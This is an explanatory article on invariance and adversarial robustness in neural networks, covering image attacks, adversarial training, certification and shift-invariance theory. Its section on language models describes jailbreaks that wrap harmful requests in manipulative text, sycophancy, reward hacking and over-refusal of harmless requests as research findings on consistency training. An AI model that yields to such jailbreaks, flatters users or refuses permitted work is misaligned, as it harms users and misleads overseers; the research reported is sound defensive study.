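# Invariance to input perturbations and adversarial robustness in neural networks

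## What do invariance and adversarial robustness mean?

Invariance and adversarial robustness describe how a trained neural network's output responds to changes in its input. A network is invariant to a change if its output stays the same. It is adversarially robust if small changes to an input don't make it err, even when someone chooses them to cause an error. Both ideas come mainly from image recognition. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small shift or a little noise, yet researchers have known since about 2013 that tiny, well-chosen changes to the pixels can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. Making the network ignore small changes often solves this problem, but it causes errors when a small change should alter the answer.

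### Classifiers, oracles and budgets

Most of the networks in this literature are classifiers. A classifier f takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values), computes a score called a logit for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Each class therefore occupies a region of the space of possible inputs, and the decision boundary is the surface where the top two classes tie. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure a classifier's robustness at an input by the length of the shortest change that alters its prediction, which is the distance from the input to the boundary.

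The oracle, O, gives the correct label for any input, including inputs that no dataset contains. A prediction is wrong if it differs from the oracle's label. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a "garbage class" (written ⊥) to the oracle's options for inputs that have no sensible label, such as static in a digit-reading task.

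In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a change to an input "semantic" if it changes the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it doesn't. For example, shifting a handwritten 3 two pixels to the left is a nuisance change, while redrawing its upper half until it reads as a 5 is a semantic one. Which changes are semantic depends on the task. Turning a picture of a cat upside down doesn't change its label, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. An ideal classifier would ignore every nuisance change and respond to every semantic one.

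No panel of people can look at every possible image, so most work on adversarial robustness substitutes a rule about size. The attacker gets a perturbation budget ε and may make any change whose norm, a measure of length, is at most ε. Three norms are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all, however much each one changes.

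ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 can rank the same changes differently. For example, a 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ0 size of 784. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 under all three. The set of inputs within ε of x is called a norm ball, and for ℓ∞ in two dimensions it is a square.

Once the norm and the budget are fixed, a classifier's robust error is

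robust error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

For each input x with label y, the attacker chooses the most damaging change δ within the budget. The formula scores 1 if the model then predicts anything other than y and 0 otherwise, and averages these scores over the data. Robust accuracy is one minus this average. Because y is the label of the original input, the formula assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. If a change does, the formula counts a prediction of the new correct label as an error.

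### Three properties called invariance

The meaning of an "invariant" network depends strongly on context, as Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. The term has at least three meanings, and people can easily switch between them without noticing when they argue about invariance and robustness.

A network f is invariant to a transformation T, such as rotation by 30 degrees, if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x. Real networks only approximate this, so Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, use a rate of invariance, the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after, for example, a random rotation of up to θ degrees. Such a transformation can change individual pixels by far more than any ordinary ℓ∞ budget allows. Rotating a white digit on a black background, for instance, turns many black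 pixels white and many white ones black.

Another kind of invariance is to every perturbation inside a norm ball, meaning that f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. These perturbations don't have to come from a specified transformation. The ball contains changes in every direction the input space allows, most of which look like faint static. If the classifier labels x correctly, this property is equivalent to zero robust error at x. Adversarial robustness, in its usual formal version, is therefore a kind of invariance.

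The remaining meaning concerns hidden features, the intermediate values that a network computes before its output. Split the network into a feature extractor f₁ and a final classifier f₂. The features are invariant to T if f₁(T(x)) = f₁(x). Kvinge and colleagues prove that invariant features guarantee an invariant output, but that the output can also be invariant when the features are not, because f₂ may discard whatever differs. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) conclude in *SEIS* that tests of the output alone therefore cannot show whether a network has lost geometric information or still holds it in another form. Lost information cannot be recovered, because if two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, no later layer can tell them apart. The definition of invariance does not require those two inputs to look alike.

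None of these definitions includes the correct label, so a useless classifier can satisfy them. For example, a classifier that returns "cat" for every image is perfectly invariant to rotation and to perturbations within any norm ball.

Robustness can also be defined for either average-case or worst-case changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as expected accuracy over changes such as fog, blur and sensor noise, weighted roughly by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst allowed change. The two can differ greatly because a random direction in a high-dimensional space rarely points at the decision boundary. For a linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs, Fawzi and colleagues prove that random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the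 worst-case change to flip a prediction, a factor of 28 for 784 pixels. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) describes average-case robustness at an input as the probability that the prediction stays the same under random noise, and adversarial robustness as depending only on whether that probability is below one.

### Two ways to fail

A classifier can err by responding to a nuisance change or by failing to respond to a semantic one. Tramèr and colleagues formally define both errors. Let x be an input that the classifier f labels correctly, so that O(x) = f(x) = y.

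- An ε-bounded *sensitivity adversarial example* is an input x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.
- An ε-bounded *invariance adversarial example* is an input x* with f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The definition of sensitivity examples does not include the oracle's label at x*. It relies on the same assumption as robust error, that all changes to the input within the budget are nuisance changes, so every resulting change in the model's prediction is a mistake. When this assumption fails, some prediction changes are correct, and only those caused by nuisance changes should count as sensitivity examples.

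The definition of an invariance example excludes the garbage class so that an attacker can't smear a digit into an unreadable blot and count the unchanged prediction as a success. It also limits the size of the change, because otherwise any 8 that the classifier misreads as a 3 would count as an invariance example for every correctly read 3 in the dataset. A change that meets both conditions is small but meaningful, as when Tramèr and colleagues turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues, who introduced the concept, set no size limit and also apply it to hidden layers. A model that fails to respond to semantic changes has excessive invariance.

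Researchers have not always been careful about which error they are counting. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in use. Under "prediction change", the prediction on the altered input differs from the prediction on the original. Under "corrupted instance", which the robust error formula uses, it differs from the original's true label. Under "error region", it differs from the true label of the altered input itself. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original and nearby inputs have the same true label. Otherwise they diverge, and even a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere can count as fragile under "prediction change" and "corrupted instance". Diochnos and colleagues prefer "error region" for that reason. However, "error region" requires true labels for altered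 inputs, which are usually missing, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses "corrupted instance" for that reason.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the oracle labels a number "positive" if it is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. If the input is 0.3 and the budget is 0.5, an attacker can reach any number from −0.2 to 0.8.

The oracle divides that interval into two parts without reference to any model. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) calls them the "oracle-invariant" set, here the numbers above 0 and up to 0.8, and the "oracle-sensitive" set, from −0.2 to 0. The smallest change that alters the true label, which Tramèr and colleagues write as ε*(x), has size 0.3. The budget is larger than that, so it allows semantic changes.

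A model with its threshold at 0.2 is too sensitive. It labels 0.3 correctly, but if the attacker lowers the input to 0.15, the prediction flips to "negative" while the true label is still "positive". A model with its threshold at −0.5 has the opposite fault. If the attacker lowers the input to −0.1, the prediction should flip, but it stays "positive". The table compares both with a model that matches the oracle exactly.

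| Model's threshold | Prediction at 0.15 (truth: positive) | Prediction at −0.1 (truth: negative) | Robust error at 0.3 | Where the model is wrong within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | negative | negative | 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0 | positive | negative | 1 | nowhere |
| −0.5 | positive | positive | 0 | −0.2 to 0 |

The model with the correct threshold has the worst possible robust error. Only the model with its threshold at −0.5 has zero robust error, yet it mislabels a fifth of the reachable interval, as much as the over-sensitive model with its threshold at 0.2. Average-case stability also favors the wrong model. If the noise is uniform over the interval, the prediction stays the same 60% of the time with the threshold at 0.2, 80% with the correct threshold and always with the threshold at −0.5.

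Reducing the budget to 0.25 removes the semantic changes, so the test no longer unfairly fails the perfect model. The model with its threshold at −0.5 still passes, though, so testing with a small budget detects excessive sensitivity but not excessive invariance.

### How networks acquire invariance

Designers can build invariance into the architecture. A layer is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its features in a predictable way. For example, a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so shifting the image by one pixel shifts the feature map by one pixel. Averaging that map over all positions, which is a form of global pooling, then gives a number that is the same wherever the object is in the image. *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes combining equivariant layers with global pooling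 as the standard way to build an invariant classifier. Similar layers exist for rotations and other groups of transformations.

Alternatively, a network can learn invariance through training. Data augmentation adds rotated, shifted or noisy copies of the training images under their original labels. A consistency loss penalizes variation more directly, by measuring how far the model's outputs or features differ between two versions of the same input and adding that difference to the training objective. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) lists other methods, including averaging a network's outputs over many transformed copies of an input and rotating each input to a standard orientation first.

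Adversarial training targets the norm ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network gives the attacked inputs their original labels. In the one-dimensional example, this procedure would teach the model that −0.1 is positive. Augmentation carries the same risk of teaching a wrong label, for example if someone rotates a 6 so far that it looks like a 9. In all these methods, a person decides in advance which changes are nuisance changes, and training builds that decision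 into the network.

### How researchers measure robustness

Finding the exact worst-case change within a budget is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers usually attack the model and count how many inputs it still classifies correctly. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the norm ball around the input, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the result is outside the ball, PGD projects it back in, then repeats the process. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step raises or lowers every pixel by the same small amount, depending on the sign of its gradient, and the projection clips each pixel's total change to the budget.

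An attack may fail because it is weak, not because the network is robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The paper proposes AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), AutoAttack has become the de facto standard, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it at fixed ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The same paper warns that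 testing at a single budget can make an attack's failure look like real robustness.

A defence may happen to defeat a fixed suite of attacks, even a varied one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of it and restricted only by the agreed budget and access. For instance, if a defence cleans the image with a step that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run that step as normal but compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker can average gradients over many runs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that this work cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it.

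Certification gives a lower bound on the same quantity. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct prediction, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) explains that attacks overestimate robustness, since a better attack might succeed, while verification underestimates it, since a method may be too loose to prove what is true. Complete methods avoid that looseness, so when they fail to certify an input, an adversarial example exists. But the problem they solve is NP-complete, which limits them to small networks. Incomplete methods scale further but sometimes fail to certify robust inputs. Some certificates are probabilistic and hold with, say, 99.9% confidence. All certificates compare the model's prediction with the original label, without checking whether the oracle would label the altered input differently. For example,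 the model with its threshold at −0.5 would receive a valid certificate at 0.3 for a budget of 0.5.

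## When does training a network to ignore perturbations make it more robust?

Training a network to ignore perturbations makes it more robust if the perturbations are close to the worst an attacker could choose and none of them changes the correct label. The best-established example is adversarial training on images. More recently, researchers have used related methods to stop language models from changing their answers in response to irrelevant or manipulative text.

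### Adversarial training and TRADES

For each small batch of training images, adversarial training first uses PGD to attack the current network (the inner maximisation), then adjusts the weights slightly to resist that attack (the outer minimisation). Perturbations that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones, so every batch needs a new attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that the repeated attacks typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Over many batches, the decision boundary moves away from the training images.

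Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative called TRADES, which starts by splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can flip them. If a classifier misreads 10 images out of 100 and an attacker can flip another 30, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error 30% and the robust error 40%. TRADES has one term for each part:

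min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is a consistency loss, which compares the network's output on the original image with its output on the perturbed image that changes the output most. The weight on the second term is 1/λ.

The second term of the TRADES loss, the penalty, does not use the correct label y. Suppose the network mistakes a dog for a cat. Adversarial training teaches it to label the perturbed image "dog". The TRADES penalty is smallest if the network still labels the perturbed image "cat", and only the ordinary loss teaches it to label the original "dog". A network that confidently labelled every image "cat" would have zero penalty. The penalty therefore enforces invariance, and any correctness has to come from the first term. Because the penalty does not need labels, developers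 can also compute it on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255 of the brightness range). Under a 20-step PGD attack, a network with standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 47.0%, and one trained with TRADES reached 56.6%. A 1,000-step attack lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.4%. In a smaller network, giving invariance more weight by raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% but cut accuracy on unperturbed images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

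The lead that TRADES had in 2019 has mostly disappeared under stronger testing. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack and a perturbation budget of 8/255. On a mid-sized network (WideResNet-28-10), standard adversarial training scored 51.0% and TRADES 51.9%, though the networks and training recipes differ from those of 2019. The paper's own best variant reached 52.1% on CIFAR-10, 28.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 22.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred. These networks were trained without extra data, a convention that makes methods easier to compare, so the scores are not upper limits on what adversarial training can achieve. Robustness to small adversarial perturbations still remains far below ordinary accuracy, which was 82.8% for the same CIFAR-10 network.

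Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial training can enforce more invariance than robustness requires. They identified training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation a tenth of the usual size could change the predicted label. Weakening or removing the perturbations on these images hardly changed the network's robustness, and suitably weak perturbations improved its accuracy on unperturbed images. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images sharply reduced robustness. They conclude that the predicted label should stay constant within the perturbation budget, but that the hidden features at each layer should ideally change in proportion to the perturbation.

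### Random perturbations and weak attacks

Training a network to ignore random perturbations can leave it with almost no robustness to adversarial ones. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to each training image and penalises any change in the output. The resulting network correctly classified 94.6% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.15% under a PGD attack. The method's consistency loss has the same general form as the TRADES penalty and differs mainly in how the perturbation is chosen. Random noise rarely points towards the decision boundary, so a network's output can stay stable under nearly all such noise even when the boundary is very close to the data.

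Searching for a bad perturbation helps only if the search is good enough. Adversarial logit pairing, a method from 2018, first attacks the network to find a perturbed image x′, then trains on

α · L(f(x′), y) + (1 − α) · L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂

where f(x) stands for the logits and α divides the ordinary loss between the perturbed and the original image. The last term pulls the two sets of logits together. Logit pairing at first appeared to make networks much more robust, but that robustness failed under stronger attacks. The penalty measures the gap only at the one point that the training attack happens to find. A network can lower it by becoming stable throughout the norm ball, or by changing so that this particular attack no longer finds the damaging points. The training loss looks the same in both cases, and only a stronger attack can tell them apart.

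### Training against rotations and shifts

Rotations and shifts avoid much of this uncertainty because three numbers describe any combination of them (an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance), so an evaluator can try a dense grid of combinations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, did so with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width. A standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8% when the attacker could choose the worst of 775 combinations for each image. Choosing the worst of ten random combinations lowered it to 20.1%, while a 200-step gradient attack lowered it only to 62.7%. The gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many local peaks for these transformations.

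Ordinary data augmentation, which applies one random rotation and shift to each training image, raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.9%. Engstrom and colleagues then tried ten random transformations per image and trained on whichever had the highest loss. This "worst-of-10" training raised worst-case accuracy to 69.2%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, augmentation raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, while worst-of-10 training raised it to 52.8% with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

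In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tested whether an explicit invariance penalty would help further. The penalty was the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the network's output probabilities for the original image and for a transformed copy. They used nearly the same range of transformations and the same grid of 775 combinations, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered the scores only slightly, so the coarser grid probably missed few successful attacks. The table gives average accuracies over five training runs.

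| Training method | CIFAR-10, original images | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, original images | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random transformations | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random transformations and penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst of 10 and penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

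Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training removed more than a fifth of the remaining worst-case errors on both datasets. The logit-pairing penalty also worked here, with 75.9% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pairing outputs can therefore be useful, even though logit pairing failed against pixel perturbations.

The penalty helped even with random transformations, where it slightly outperformed worst-of-10 training without a penalty. The Gaussian noise penalty, however, left almost no robustness, probably because images have so many more dimensions. A rotation and shift has only three parameters, so over many training steps some random draws will land near the worst transformation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so random draws practically never come near the worst perturbation.

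Training a network to ignore one kind of perturbation does not necessarily make it ignore another. Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained network under rotations and shifts was 6.0%, only slightly better than the standard network's 2.8%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it was 1.2%, far below the standard network's 26.0%. Training on rotations may also make a network less robust to pixel perturbations, which these spatial tests do not measure.

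### Transfer to new categories

If a network has learned to ignore blur, it should recognise a blurred cat even if the only blurred images in its training set were of dogs. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, using ImageNet and FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 388 people. They trained networks on some categories both with and without a transformation, and on the rest only without it. They then measured accuracy on transformed images from each group separately. They repeated the experiment with 12 transformations and different numbers of transformed categories.

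The more categories were transformed in training, the better the network recognised transformed images of the other categories. The transfer was strong for blur and for filters that keep only fine detail, but amounted to a few percentage points for rotations of 90 or 180 degrees. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object across the whole image, while blur changes only local detail.

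They also measured invariance inside the network. For each neuron that responded to an image, they compared its activity f before and after the transformation T:

h(x) = 1 − | f(T(x)) − f(x) | / ( f(T(x)) + f(x) )

A neuron scores 1 if its activity stays the same and 0 if the transformation switches it fully on or off. Networks with higher average scores recognised more transformed images from categories that were never transformed in training. Accuracy on the other categories had no such relationship with invariance. When very few categories were transformed in training, the network recognised transformed images of those categories almost perfectly, with little internal invariance. It had apparently learned to use the transformation as a clue, since if only three people appear blurred in training, a blurred face probably belongs to one of them. Consistent with this, the network tended to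 mistake blurred images of other people for those few.

High accuracy on transformed images is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the transformation. These tests used fixed transformations rather than ones chosen by an attacker, but an attacker who knew which categories had never appeared rotated in training would know to try rotating images from those categories first.

### Training language models to ignore irrelevant text

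Language models have a similar problem. A model may answer a question correctly when asked directly, but agree with a wrong answer if the user mentions believing it (sycophancy). It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when someone wraps the same request in manipulative text (a jailbreak). *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls both failures of invariance, because superficial changes to the prompt change the response even though the underlying request stays the same.

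Consistency training tries to remove this dependence. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of it on Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both versions start with pairs of prompts. Each pair has a clean prompt and a "wrapped" one, which adds a misleading hint or manipulative text to the same request.

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's own response to the clean prompt, then trains the model to produce that response to the wrapped prompt.
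- Activation consistency training (ACT) compares hidden activations. It penalises the squared distance between the activations on the wrapped prompt and those that the original model had on the clean prompt, over the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share.

As with the TRADES penalty, neither loss contains a correct answer from outside the model.

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, without lowering accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. BCT was much better at preventing jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Across two sets of such requests, the BCT model answered 75.5% and the ACT model 88.3%, but attacks succeeded against the ACT model 38.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for BCT. Irpan and colleagues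 expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would reduce the unnecessary refusals. The tests included no prompts designed to defeat the newly trained models, so they are weak evidence of how the models would hold up against adaptive attacks, which have broken many image defences that did well on fixed tests.

Training can also change behavior that it did not target. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained a Gemma model to respond calmly after repeated rejection by a user. BCT raised the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 49% to 87%, although ordinary instruction training raised it to 65%. Three methods that act on internal activations, including ACT, lowered the rate to between 34% and 39%.

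Consistency training can also preserve an existing fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave in various ways, then applied seven consistency methods. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani hypothesize that consistency training suppresses behavior that varies from one prompt or sample to the next and strengthens behavior that is stable. Irpan and colleagues partly avoided this danger in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused in their clean form.

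A model trained to ignore misleading hints may also learn to ignore useful ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with BCT, ACT, a method that matches attention patterns, and the method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which rewards a model for choosing the hinted answer about as often as it would without the hint. The hints were statements such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but right hints lost about as much influence. To compare the two fairly, they tested right and wrong hints on questions that a model got wrong without a hint. Before training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time. After training, they followed both less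 often, by nearly the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points.

A hint doesn't change which option is correct, so adding one is a nuisance change. But a model that doesn't know the answer can lose useful evidence by ignoring the hint. Gupta and colleagues tried to solve this by changing BCT's training targets to account for whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened BCT's overall effect.

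The invariance also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question, and when the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Placing hints at several positions during BCT training made BCT work for hints at the end too, but in one of the two models it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

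### Why the changes must be nuisance changes

In the successful cases, the correct response stayed the same across the changes used in training. A house number tilted by 20 degrees is still the same number, and a harmful request is still harmful inside a fictional story. Yang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, invariance to transformations such as rotation need not reduce accuracy. They assume that an image and its transformed versions all have the same label probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss then also minimises the ordinary loss. On SVHN, where small rotations don't change the digit, worst-of-10 training with the penalty improved accuracy on the original images from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by nearly two points, so the theorem's ideal conditions don't always hold in practice.

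The proof requires every image to belong to exactly one group, but norm balls overlap. An image halfway between a 3 and a 5 can lie within the perturbation budget of both, so no single label for it would agree with both digits. Such overlaps between classes are rare when the budget is small, which is why adversarial training can work well. With larger budgets, a robust classifier may ignore changes that people consider meaningful.

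In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always reach the next strip. A classifier that labels everything positive is wrong half the time, but no perturbation changes its output, so its robust error is also 50%. As 1/λ grows, TRADES moves from the perfect classifier towards the one that labels everything positive.

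## Can built-in invariance to shifts or rotations make a network easier to fool?

Built-in shift invariance can make a network easier to fool. A classifier that gives the same answer for every shifted copy of an image cannot use evidence that depends on position, and the remaining evidence may be so faint that a tiny perturbation cancels it. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for linear classifiers and for one simple kind of very wide network. Their experiments on real images mostly agree but are harder to interpret, and some later work reports that built-in symmetry makes networks more robust.

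### Why only the mean brightness is left

The proof concerns circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge. A linear classifier multiplies each of the image's d pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and compares this score with a threshold T:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … (one term for each pixel)

Suppose the classifier puts an image and all its circular shifts in the same class. All d scores then fall on the same side of T, and so does their average. Over the full set of shifts, each pixel value visits each position exactly once, so the average of the shifted images is a flat grey image with the mean brightness of the original. The average score is therefore

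average score = (mean of the pixels) × (sum of the weights)

The weights are the same for every pixel, so the class can depend only on the image's mean brightness. The classifier could not tell a 3 from a 5 drawn with the same amount of ink. Singla and colleagues define an image's DC component, the engineering term for the constant part of a signal, as the sum of its pixels divided by √d. A linear classifier can separate two classes and all their shifts only if every image in one class has a larger DC component than every image in the other.

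The same average also limits the margin. If the weight vector is scaled to length 1, the average score equals the DC component of the weights times the DC component of the image. The DC component of the weights is at most 1, and reaches 1 only when all the weights equal 1/√d, so the average scores of two images differ by no more than their DC components do. The margin depends on the least favourable shift of each image, so it can't exceed this difference. Equal weights reach the limit because shifting an image then leaves its score unchanged. The largest possible margin is therefore the smallest difference between the DC components of two images in opposite classes.

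### One white dot and one black dot

Singla and colleagues apply the theorem to a task with only two images. One has a white dot (pixel value 1) on a grey background (0), and the other has a black dot (−1) in the same place.

A classifier that doesn't have to be shift-invariant can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. The two images are a distance of 2 apart and the boundary runs halfway between them, so an attacker needs a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1. That perturbation erases the dot and leaves a plain grey image, which a person couldn't classify either.

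The shift-invariant classifier uses only the total brightness, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, with the boundary at 0. The attacker can bring the white dot to the boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/d, a perturbation of length √(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d. For a 28-by-28 image, that length is 1/28, or about 0.036. Each pixel changes by only 0.0013, about a sixth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the dot still looks white. For a 224-by-224 image, a common size for ImageNet networks, the distance is 1/224, or about 0.0045. The ℓ∞ distance shrinks even faster, from 1 to 1/d.

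The darkened image is a sensitivity adversarial example because the correct label hasn't changed. The classifier should ignore shifts, but doing so forces it to rely on total brightness, which makes it far too sensitive to slight darkening.

The fully connected classifier, however, is vulnerable to shifts. If the white dot moves one pixel to the left, the classifier's score drops to 0, exactly on the boundary, because all the weight is still on the old position. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) prove that for any finite group of linear transformations, an invariant linear network's output depends only on the average of an image's transformed copies. For circular shifts this average is flat grey, but for the four quarter-turn rotations it is an overlay of four pictures, which keeps much more detail. They also compare an invariant network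 with a fully connected one trained on the same images. If the transformations preserve length and an invariant linear classifier can separate the classes, the invariant network's margin, measured over all transformed copies of the training images, is at least as wide. In the dot example, the invariant network's smallest distance to the boundary is 1/√d, while the fully connected network's is 0.

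The two theorems are compatible because they concern margins on different images. Singla and colleagues measure the fully connected classifier's margin on the two original images, while Chen and Zhu measure it on every shifted copy. Chen and Zhu also prove that a fully connected linear network trained on all the transformed copies converges to the same classifier as the invariant network. The narrow margin therefore results from requiring invariance, whether the designer builds it into the network or the network learns it in training.

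Whether shift invariance is worth the smaller margin depends on the task. If the dots can appear anywhere, no linear classifier can achieve a margin above 1/√d, but if they always appear in the same place, shift invariance removes most of the margin without any benefit. Singla and colleagues therefore suggest removing invariances that a network doesn't need for good performance. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give an example of a task that does need invariance: predicting a molecule's properties, where even a very large perturbation, such as a rotation, need not change the input's meaning.

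### What the kernel argument adds

Most neural networks are not linear, and a nonlinear shift-invariant network can use much more than an image's mean brightness. For example, a filter can respond to vertical edges, and pooling can then measure how much vertical edge the image contains, wherever it is. Singla and colleagues therefore needed a separate argument to show that a neural network could fail the same way the linear classifier does.

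The analysis uses the known result that an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent on squared error makes the same predictions as kernel regression, which labels a new input z by comparing it with every training image. The similarity measure, k(z, x), is the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's architecture and initialisation but not on the data. If the only training images are x and its negative −x, with opposite labels, the prediction is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x).

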